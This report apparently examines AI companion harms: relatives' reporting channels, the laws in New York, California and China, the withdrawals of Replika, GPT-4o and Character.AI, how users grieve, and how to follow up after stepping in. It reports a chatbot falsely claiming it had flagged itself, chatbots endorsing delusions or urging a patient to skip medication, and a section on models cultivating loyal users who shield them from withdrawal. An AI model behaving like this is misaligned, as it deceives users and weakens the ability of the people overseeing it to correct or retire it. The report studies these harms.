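2. The company thanks them, but doesn't confirm that the person has an account.
3. Software checks recent conversations, including what the chatbot has been writing.
4. If it finds nothing, the company does nothing and deletes the report after a set time.
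5. If it finds a problem, the company starts with the chatbot, for example by using a safer model without the old chats.
6. A trained reviewer decides whether to offer the user a crisis worker or alert a contact they have chosen. The person who made the report gets no special access.

An abusive husband could still use this to have a stranger read his wife's messages. Having software check first would limit that, and so would ignoring repeated reports that turn up nothing. The husband would learn nothing about her and couldn't get her account closed. Dex would have learned nothing either, which would have been hard on him, but the company might have changed what his wife was reading.

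Users need a reporting channel too, and it has to be outside the conversation. According to Fortune (2025), ChatGPT falsely told Brooks that it had reported itself, and added that "multiple critical flags" had been submitted from that session. A user who believes such a claim has no reason to contact a real person.

### What the law requires

New York's law on AI companions requires operators to remind users that the companion isn't human. Operators must also make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

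California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which may well include general-purpose ones. As enacted, it bars operators from offering such a chatbot without a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring at-risk users to crisis services, and operators must publish it. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many referrals they made. That will finally produce public numbers, but they won't show how many people got help. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

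Neither law requires a company to look for delusions or dependence in its users, or to tell their relatives anything. A company could comply with both laws by showing someone like Rottenberg a hotline number.

China's internet regulator proposed much more in its draft rules for human-like AI services, published in December 2025. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and step in if they found extreme emotions or addiction. They would have to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use and let people leave easily. If a user explicitly spoke of suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Providers would encourage older users to name an emergency contact, and would alert that person to threats to the user's health, life or property. The draft could change before it takes effect,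 so companies and families will need to check the version in force.

The mention of property is unusual. It could cover someone like the woman who thought she was helping Elon Musk, if an AI companion rather than a fraudster had been asking for the money. But constantly assessing users' emotions creates a sensitive record, which the state in China may be able to obtain. The arithmetic of false alarms also applies to these assessments, especially assessments of something as vague as dependence.

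**None of the three gives relatives of an adult user a right to be heard.** The Chinese draft comes closest. It would require providers to run a complaints system and give guardians of children several controls, but it wouldn't oblige a provider to investigate a wife's report about her husband. California's right to sue might help some families after a death. A modest addition to any of these laws could require companies to accept relatives' reports, check them within a fixed time, and publish how many reports they received and how often they found a problem.

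## Removing or replacing a system that users defend

If a product keeps harming people, the company can remove a feature, replace the model or bar a group of users. The change also affects people who were doing well, such as Lonnie DiNello with her family of ChatGPT characters, and some users will fight it. Replika, OpenAI and Character.AI have each made a change of this kind.

### Replika, 2023

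On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content on the app. Replika had 20 days to comply or face a heavy fine. It tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere, without telling them first. Companions that used to flirt now replied, "let's change the subject". Users had paid for the feature and didn't know why it had been removed or whether it would come back. Some wrote that they were in crisis, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide hotlines. On March 24, the company let anyone who had joined before February 1 return to the old version.

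*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the change. Daily posts quadrupled, and the negative share rose from about 25% to 38%. There was no such rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after another Replika update that June. Posts containing phrases such as "I want to die" or "I feel alone" rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. The study didn't follow individual users, so it can't show how many people got worse or for how long.

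### GPT-4o, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) calculates that GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days. During the launch broadcast, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy, which probably made the backlash worse. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company brought the model back as an option for paying customers.

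Users didn't get quite the same service back. In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. In November, an OpenAI employee wrote on X that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon".

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. The Guardian reported that people with AI partners saw the date, the day before Valentine's Day, as cruel mockery. Posts under #Keep4o peaked around the retirement, but this time OpenAI kept to its decision.

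### Character.AI, 2025

Character.AI faced lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers, including Sewell Setzer. In October 2025, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters in about four weeks. In the meantime, it limited them to two hours a day and later lowered the limit. Neither Replika nor OpenAI had reduced use gradually like this.

Several users still called the ban "absolute hell", according to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026). The researchers think the ban was necessary. They found very little public discussion of safety measures for minors, so their study can't show whether the gradual reduction made the ban easier to bear.

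### How people mourn a companion

De Freitas and colleagues also asked 120 Replika users to imagine that things they were fond of no longer existed. On a 100-point scale, expected mourning averaged 75 for a pet, 64 for their Replika and 47 for a favourite brand. Users also expected to mourn their Replika more than a favourite app, car, voice assistant or game character.

Users expected to mourn their Replika more than a favourite app, but to be equally disappointed at losing either, which suggests that "mourning" wasn't just a stronger word for annoyance. But they were guessing about a future loss. The researchers also recruited them through Replika's official forums, with help from its chief executive, and casual users would probably mourn less.

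An update can hurt users even if it improves the product. In another experiment, 302 users of AI companions imagined one of three updates. Their expected mourning was 14 if nothing about the companion changed, 21 if it understood language better, and 40 if it could talk to thousands more people at once and was in love with over 600 of them.

De Freitas reports that Replika's change led to more sadness and more talk of total loss than the switch to GPT-5 did. After both updates, users who wrote about the chatbot as a partner more often showed signs of poor mental health and longing for the old version. A company could therefore expect the worst reactions from a minority of users, some of whom it can identify in advance.

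### What the #Keep4o campaign wanted

People defended GPT-4o for practical as well as emotional reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts by 381 accounts from the nine days around the model's first removal. Two researchers coded every post and found relational attachment in 402 (27%) and dependence on GPT-4o as a tool, mainly for work, in 192 (13%). Both appeared in 93 posts. Well over half of all the posts fitted none of the study's ten codes.

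Some users were attached to a particular character. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. By contrast, a user with a creative business called losing the model without notice "a huge blow". Others objected mainly to having no say. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

Lai then tested whether losing the choice changed the kind of protest. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were almost twice as likely as the rest to mention users' rights (28% against 15%), but not significantly more likely to mention grief or friendship. Among the 31 posts with the most coercive language, such as "forced", 52% mentioned rights. This fits the theory of reactance, though 31 posts is a very small sample, and someone who writes "forced" may already be thinking about rights.

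Wu's study covers much more of the campaign, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model people were campaigning for, sorted the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to interpret. The most common main theme was OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company, narrowly ahead of people's experiences with GPT-4o. Each accounted for about 15% of the sorted posts, while only 2% were mainly about alternatives.

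About 40% of the interpretable posts gave a reason for keeping the model, and 48% made a specific demand. A post could count in more than one category.

| What the posts said | Share |
|---|---|
| **Reasons, among posts that gave one** | |
| Trust or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The model's style or the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
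| Wider social or ethical values | 25% |
| Personal support, or a history of working together | 11% |
| **Demands, among posts that made one** | |
| OpenAI should explain itself and take responsibility | 46% |
| Keep or restore GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop rerouting chats or altering the model's behaviour | 21% |
| Give users more control over which model they use | 20% |
| Fair notice, time to switch or an adequate replacement | 12% |
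| Compensation or another remedy | 1% |

Both studies suggest that losing a work tool was a minor reason for the protest. Attachment to the model was the most common reason, but fewer than half of the posts that gave a reason mentioned it. Complaints about OpenAI's behavior were at least as common as requests to bring the model back.

The percentages are rough. Wu had checked the coding of reasons on only 200 posts and hadn't yet checked the coding of themes or demands. Each account posted about ten times on average, so a few busy campaigners may have a large effect on the percentages. People who had merely lost a useful tool may also have cancelled their subscriptions without using the hashtag.

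### Whether the newer models were colder

Many campaigners said the models that replaced GPT-4o lacked GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this claim with 14 scripted conversations, including one with a lonely retiree who comes to depend on the AI and one with a 17-year-old who self-harms. They ran each conversation five times on three OpenAI models. An automated judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

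| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The small differences in empathy could be due to chance. The other two rows show real changes, where GPT-5-mini, the replacement, was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis but worse at avoiding unsafe advice. In the self-harm conversation, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 early on, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. When the user was having panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored only 7.64 for avoiding unsafe advice, against 9.68 for GPT-4o.

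Keeman and Keeman suggest that users missed GPT-4o because its replies varied more. Users remember an occasional brilliant answer, and a person in crisis may not notice that the model has missed the danger. However, o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and nobody campaigned for it. The researchers reply that few people used o4-mini for conversation, but they didn't test either explanation on users.

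The study has bigger problems as a test of the complaint. Michael Keeman founded the company that makes the scoring tool, and nobody has yet checked its scores against the judgments of human experts. The study tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, so users who moved to the full GPT-5 were using a different model. All three models tested had instructions to be warm and no memory of the user.

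Someone who misses a particular character, such as "Rui", may be right that the new model sounds different, since average empathy scores don't measure that. But the results are evidence against the broader claim that OpenAI's newer models can't respond with empathy. So is the experiment with the fictional user Lee, in which human raters judged GPT-4o the least warm of five models.

### Whether loyal users can protect a faulty model

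Suppose a company trains its models on user approval, and people grow very attached to one of them. The company then discovers that this model harms some users. The most attached users have the most reason to defend it, and many of them pay for it, so the company keeps it longer than an equally harmful model that nobody cared about. This can happen without any planning by the model. The effect could be stronger if the model also uses caregiving capture or adopts personas that recruit defenders.

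*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists a tendency to make users protective as a potentially harmful trait, though it calls its causal account speculative. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) argues that attachment gives a company less time to make safety changes without a severe backlash. Naito's evidence is 150 posts from the first two days after GPT-4o's removal. Attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. The posts show how quickly people expressed grief, and may show that companies should expect different reactions in different countries, but they are not evidence that any company delayed a safety change.

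OpenAI's own conduct is better evidence. The company restored GPT-4o within days of removing it. Later that August, as Wu notes, it described GPT-5 as reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o, but it kept the older model in ChatGPT until February 2026. OpenAI later said that some users had needed more time to switch and preferred the older model's style. The protest delayed the withdrawal but didn't prevent it.

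The campaigners can fairly reply that they were paying customers and that OpenAI gave them almost no warning before taking away something they used. When Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985, angry customers got the old one back in less than three months, and nobody took their anger as a sign that they had been manipulated. About 13% of the #Keep4o posts that made a demand objected to stigma, such as descriptions of users as addicted or delusional. If OpenAI treated every complaint as a symptom, its customers would have no way to tell it that it had made a mistake.

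This reply seems right about the individual campaigners, because loving a product and wanting it back isn't evidence of manipulation. Researchers would need the private chats to find out whether GPT-4o had encouraged anyone to campaign for it, and Lai and Wu had only public posts.

But the safety worry remains even if every campaigner is well informed and none has been manipulated, because their protest could keep a model available while it harms other people. Those people are unlikely to campaign against the model, because some still believe in it and others have died.

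Customers who protest should have a lot of influence over notice, refunds, records and what the replacement can do, but whether a harmful model stays available should depend on test results and reports of harm. Ideally the company would decide and publish before launch which results would make it withdraw the model, so that it isn't setting the standard in the middle of a protest.

### How to withdraw a system

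No major platform had designed an ending for AI companions when Poonsiriwong and colleagues published their study in February 2026. They used a language model to help search 307,717 posts from five Reddit forums, and closely read about 800 that concerned losing a companion or having it changed.

Some users move to another service or try to restore the old behaviour. Those who thought the change was reversible tended to get stuck in repeated attempts. One wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". Users who had ended the relationship themselves seemed to find more closure. They may have been more ready to leave, but the pattern is a reason to make endings clear and give users some control over them.

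The procedure below combines suggestions from these studies with lessons from the three withdrawals.

| Step | What the company does | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Give notice | Announces the date, the reason and what will replace the system | No. OpenAI gave two weeks in 2026, with no comparison group |
| 2. Change in stages | Stops new sign-ups, reduces hours, and runs the old and new versions side by side for a short time | No. Character.AI reduced minors' hours, but there are no published results |
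| 3. Let users keep their memories | Provides the chats in a file that people can read without the app | No |
| 4. Offer human support | Arranges trained staff and peer groups for the weeks around the date | No, not for this kind of loss |
| 5. Avoid surprise reversals | Says at the start whether the decision is final, and keeps to it | No. Only an option to go back has been tested, and only in an imagined update |

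Users should get less notice of a change when the danger is greater. A company that finds its chatbot encouraging suicide should stop that behaviour the same day and explain afterwards. If users are slowly becoming more dependent, a few weeks' warning probably does little extra harm. The company should announce the change in plain words. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that the companion could also acknowledge the coming change, but a companion that says it is about to die may make users desperate to save it. If it says anything, a short, fixed message would be safer than one the model generates.

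Staging a shutdown matters partly because if a million people lose a companion on the same night, crisis services will hear from many of them in the same week. A company could randomly assign users different shutdown dates, compare people who had lost the system with people who still had it, and pause if the first group was doing badly. This delay wouldn't be acceptable for a system that was putting lives at risk.

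A record of the chats lets a user keep something that mattered to them and lets a doctor see what the chatbot wrote. It could also help someone stay absorbed in the relationship. Users should probably still have it, since these are their own conversations, but the company doesn't need to add a ready-made description of the persona.

**Support** has to reach people who won't ask for it. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) points out that users may play down their grief because they expect others to judge them, which also hides it from anyone evaluating the change. When Replika removed erotic roleplay, unpaid forum moderators posted hotline numbers. A company that knows the date of a change in advance can arrange support itself.

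**Reversals**, which let users return to the old version, are the hardest step to get right because the only experiment appears to favour them. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update. If the update made the companion cold, expected mourning averaged 51 out of 100, or 39 if users could return to the old version. If the update changed nothing, that option raised expected mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference.

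A company that changes an AI companion for commercial reasons should consider keeping the old version available. It can't do that if the old version harms people. Restoring a harmful version after a week of protest puts users back at risk and gives them reason to expect that the next withdrawal won't last either. If the withdrawal was a mistake, the company should still reverse it, but it should explain what new evidence changed its mind.

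Relatives can prepare too. Suppose a woman named Ruth has an AI companion called Walter, and the company behind it announces that it will close the app in six weeks. Her son may be relieved, but he shouldn't tell her so. He could help her save the conversations she wants to keep, ask her friend from the choir to visit the week the app closes, and be with her on the evenings when she usually talked to Walter. If she cries, he can accept that she misses Walter without believing that Walter was real.

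## Checking whether an intervention worked

When the company that runs Walter, Ruth's invented companion, closes its app, her use of it will fall to zero, but her son will learn very little from that about how she is. She could be relieved, grieving or already talking to a new Walter on another app. Use is the easiest thing to count, but only one of five things an intervention might improve.

| What might improve | What to record | How it can mislead on its own |
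|---|---|---|
| Harm | Sleep, money lost, missed work or medication, danger to anyone | A payment block can stop the losses without changing the belief |
| Use | Hours and messages, from the app's records if the user shares them | The user may have switched apps |
| Relationships | Whom the user sees or calls, and how those meetings go | A couple can keep the peace by never mentioning the chatbot |
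| Judgement | Whether the user checks big claims and decisions with other people | The user may say the right things to end an argument |
| The user's own later view | What the user thinks helped or hurt | Shame, gratitude or leftover loyalty can colour the answer |

Harm should count most, since it was the reason for stepping in. Less use matters only if the use was causing harm.

### When one part improves without the others

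Singapore's first restriction order stopped a woman's payments to "Elon Musk" but left her belief intact. Allan Brooks told Harrison Dupré that some people are so deep in a delusion that they see it in everything and "don't need ChatGPT anymore". Someone checking only their chat logs would think they had recovered.

Etienne Brisson's uncle now understands that AlisS wasn't sentient, so his judgement seems to have returned. But he is still ashamed, and Brisson told The Hustle he thinks there is "still some craving, or some wish that it was real".

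Harm can also outlast the relationship that caused it. In *The Mental Health Impacts of Internet Scams*, Balcombe (2025) surveyed 25 Australians who had fallen for the same investment scam he had. Post-traumatic stress was still common one to two years later, even among people who had lost little. The sample was small, many respondents were angry with their banks, and the results were self-reported.

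In one published case, all five parts improved together. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old with psychosis whose chatbot, "Noah", encouraged him to skip his medication. His clinicians switched him to monthly injections and explained how chatbots flatter people. He and his clinicians agreed that he would delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory, use it only for short supervised tasks and join an in-person support group. Over about three months he became less convinced of his delusions, used the chatbot less and saw more people. He also said he was disappointed in Noah for misleading him.

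His clinicians changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which helped. Three months is also a short time to watch for a relapse.

### How often people go back

The best figures on relapse come from fraudsters' own records. The National Institute of Justice's *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers’ Own Records* (2025) describes four mail scams with almost 1.4 million victims, 62% of whom paid more than once. The second payment came an average of 201 days after the first, so a family that stopped checking after three months could easily miss it. Among people who paid more than 20 times, the gap between later payments shrank to about 20 days.

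These were mostly small payments for fake prizes or psychic readings, so romance fraud may follow a different pattern. The records also leave out anything the victims paid to other fraudsters.

Following up with past victims can reduce repeat fraud. *Calling all fraud fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,253 past victims of mail fraud. Some received a series of mailings that explained fraudsters' methods and encouraged them to become "fraud fighters". Over four months, the mailings cut repeat victimisation by five percentage points. *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign* (Langton and DeLiema, 2025) gives the same result as a 22% reduction, which implies a fall from roughly 23% to 18%.

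To check whether an intervention had worked, postal inspectors watched the mail for new payments to fraudsters, which is more reliable than asking victims whether they have paid again. But they would have counted a victim who had moved on to a telephone scam as a success.

Many people also return to abusive partners. Griffing, Ragin and colleagues (2002), in *Domestic Violence Survivors' Self-Identified Reasons for Returning to Abusive Relationships*, interviewed 90 women in a shelter. Two thirds had left their partner before and gone back, yet 74% of the 90 said they were "not at all likely" to return this time. The study didn't track whether they returned, so they may have been right. Still, a user's promise never to open the app again is weak evidence that they won't.

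An attempt to leave can still help even if the person goes back. In four of the eight studies of previous separations reviewed in *Leaving an Abusive Partner* (Anderson and Saunders, 2003), women who had left more often before were more likely to leave this time. The review also found that some women who had just left were doing worse psychologically than women who had stayed, so a family that checked only in the first weeks might conclude that leaving had been a mistake.

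Researchers disagree about whether leaving an abusive partner makes people safer. CWRP's *Research Watch* summarises a Chicago study in which leaving cut the odds of further violence by about two thirds. *Does leaving an abusive partner lead to a decline in victimization?* (Ahmadabadi, Najman and colleagues, 2018) followed 1,265 young Australians from about age 21 to 30 and found no significant link between changing partners and later abuse. Both could be right, since someone can escape one violent partner and meet another within nine years. Some also stay in danger from the partner they left. *When Ending the Relationship Doesn't End the Violence* (Fleury, Sullivan and Bybee, 2000) found that former partners assaulted more than a third of women in the two years after the women left a shelter.

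Practical help seems to have lasting effects. *Using Longitudinal Data to Understand the Trajectory of Intimate Violence Over Time* describes a randomised trial in which trained students helped women who were leaving a shelter find support and services. Two years later, these women had experienced less violence and reported a better quality of life and more social support. The researchers measured each outcome separately, and a study of affected users should do the same.

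### What happens after an AI spiral

There is very little evidence on people who leave AI spirals. The most detailed account of a relapse is in *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), which describes "Ms. A", a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. The delusion disappeared in hospital but came back three months later.

By then she was using ChatGPT heavily again, but her psychiatrist had also stopped her antipsychotic and restarted a stimulant, and she had lost sleep while travelling. The second delusion arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement, so keeping her off ChatGPT might not have prevented it.

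Other accounts suggest that people often go back to chatbots quickly. Brooks told Harrison Dupré that some members of the support group relapse and return to the group three days later. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) describes teenagers who deleted Character.AI and reinstalled it days or weeks later, often when they felt low. Neither source can show how common this is.

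Some people recover. In Reboot's *Surviving AI Psychosis*, Anthony Tan describes having some nightmares and flashbacks after his release from a psychiatric ward, but also finishing his exams and resuming his life. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people about their spirals, but only in retrospect.

The largest set of cases doesn't provide a recovery rate either. Of the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, 8 mentioned recovery, 30 mentioned continuing symptoms, and the rest didn't clearly mention one or the other. The raters also agreed poorly on which reports described a recovery (kappa 0.35), so future studies need to define recovery in advance.

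In the closest thing to a controlled follow-up, Zhao and colleagues studied ordinary ChatGPT users who agreed to stop using AI for two weeks. Two weeks after the experiment ended, these users still reported using AI less and feeling less lonely than the comparison group. Their ChatGPT records also showed less use, but the difference was not statistically significant. People may overstate how much they have cut down, so an app's records are a better measure where the user agrees to share them.

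### A follow-up plan for a family

Nobody has tested a schedule for families. This one takes its dates from the relapses described above.

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Before starting | Note the user's sleep, spending, work, medication, friendships and chatbot use, and what should be better in three months |
| After two or three days | Check that the user is safe and still in touch |
| Every week for a month | Look at the same short list, expecting some returns to the app |
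| At three months | Compare with the first notes, ask the user what has helped, and decide whether to continue |
| At seven months | Look for a return, especially new payments |
| At one year | Ask the user again how they see the whole episode |

The family should also check after anything that could set off a relapse, such as several bad nights or a change of medication. They should write down only what they see or what the user tells them, and be open about it. A user who fears surveillance may never trust the family again after finding a secret diary about themselves.

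A willing user can help plan for a relapse while they are well. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) describes a proposed "digital safety plan" that the user writes with a clinician. It could list the themes of past delusions and include instructions for how the AI should respond if they return. The user could delete those instructions during a relapse, so a friend should have a copy of the list.

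**When to change the approach.** If anyone is in danger, the family should call a clinician or emergency services straight away. If the user has begun to avoid one relative, someone else should take over the contact. If nothing on the list has improved after three months, the family should try something different, and what they try could depend on how the person uses the chatbot. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries and suggest that finding a substitute may work better for people hooked on roleplay than for those who want a companion or can't stop asking questions.

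A single return to the chatbot isn't a reason to give up. Di Basilio, Guglielmucci and Livanou (2022) note in *Conceptualising the separation from an abusive partner* that relatives' support can fade after a victim has tried to leave several times. The family could agree at the start who will stay in touch if the user goes back, and who will take over if that person is worn out.

**Noticing harm from the intervention.** The family should look at how the user behaved in the days after each step. If a user starts hiding their phone and stops visiting after every talk about the chatbot, the talks may be doing harm, even if the user says they have cut down. The family can pause the talks for a few weeks and see whether the visits resume. They can also ask, "Is anything I'm doing making this harder?", though the user may find it easier to answer a friend.

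Sadness after losing an AI companion doesn't by itself mean that the intervention failed, but a user who talks about suicide needs help the same day. If the user has become more isolated and hasn't benefited in other ways, the family should consider reversing the intervention, unless it is protecting someone from serious danger.

### A follow-up plan for a platform

A company can compare thousands of users, but it can't see what they do after they close the app. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion. After an update made the companion distant, the user felt rejection and grief, and quit. In the platform's figures, this person would appear only as a heavy user who had stopped.

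1. **Set the test in advance.** Publish which results would count as success and which would make the company stop or reverse the change.
2. **Keep a comparison group.** If a delay is safe, introduce the change for a random half of users first.
3. **Record more than use.** Count how often the chatbot endorses delusions, how often users mention a crisis, how many accept offers of help, and how many complain or leave.
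4. **Look early and late.** Check daily for the first week, then after one, three, seven and twelve months.
5. **Ask people, including those who left.** Users could agree beforehand to let independent researchers contact them. An account may go quiet because its owner has recovered, switched to another chatbot or died.

The company should revise its approach if the chatbot still endorses delusions, or if users often undo the change by pasting saved personas into new chats. If users with the changed chatbot send more crisis messages than the comparison group, that would suggest the change itself is doing harm. The company should then pause the rollout to everyone else and offer human support to those affected, but it shouldn't restore a version it knows is dangerous.

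### A trial of family training

No trial has tested whether training relatives helps affected users. A good trial would recruit relatives of adults who refuse help and randomly assign them to about ten sessions of Community Reinforcement and Family Training (CRAFT), adapted for chatbot use, or to the same number of ordinary counselling sessions. An independent assessor would first check whether the relative was mistreating the user. Families in immediate danger would get emergency help instead of joining the trial.

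The main outcome would be whether the user had accepted help within six months. Interviewers who didn't know which training a family had received would also measure the five outcomes in the table, at six and twelve months. An independent committee would watch for violence, suicide attempts and broken contact, and could stop the trial.

The number of families needed depends on how large an effect the researchers expect. For each group, it is roughly:

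n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of users who accept help in the two groups. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5% if the training makes no difference. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the expected difference if it is real.

The 1999 trial of CRAFT found 64% engagement, against 30% for families who prepared a confrontation. To detect a gap that large:

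n = 7.84 × (0.2304 + 0.21) ÷ 0.34² ≈ 30 per group

Later trials were less encouraging, so it would be safer to plan for 45% against 30%:

n = 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.21) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 160 per group

Some families will also drop out. In the Danish trial of CRAFT, 60% of relatives answered the follow-up. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 267 families per group to end up with 160. Recruiting more wouldn't remove the bias if the families doing worst were the ones who stopped answering.

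Recruiting at a single hospital would be slow. Bergson and colleagues found 28 cases among more than 215,000 patients, including 24 from the 23 months after GPT-4o's release, or about one a month. At that rate, finding even 60 families would take five years if all of them agreed to take part. Those patients were also already in care, whereas the trial needs people who refuse it. Support groups are a better place to recruit, since the Human Line Project collected 90 usable reports from relatives, partners and friends in about six months. But families who find such a group may be unusually determined.

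**Consent** is difficult because the relative agrees to take part, but the trial studies the user. Asking the user first could start the argument that the training is meant to prevent, and might exclude the most entrenched users. Researchers could begin with the relative's observations, collect as little private information as possible, and ask the user's permission before requesting chat logs or medical records. They would then know least about the users who refused. An ethics committee would have to decide whether the possible benefit justified studying those users without their agreement.

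Using a waiting list as the control group would make the training look more effective, but it would leave worried families without help for months. Ordinary counselling is a fairer comparison but may work nearly as well as the training. In the Swedish trial, the figures were 33% for CRAFT and 31% for counselling, and confirming a gap that small would require about 8,500 families per group.

Having no control group would be worse. Families tend to ask for help when things are at their worst, so some users would improve anyway. Many people also lose interest in a chatbot on their own. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers asked volunteers to use a companion every day for three weeks. Only 14 of 65 carried on at all afterwards, compared with 40 of 65 who had played word games instead. These volunteers hadn't chosen a companion for themselves,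 so affected users would probably stop less often. But a trial without a control group couldn't show how many would have stopped without the training.
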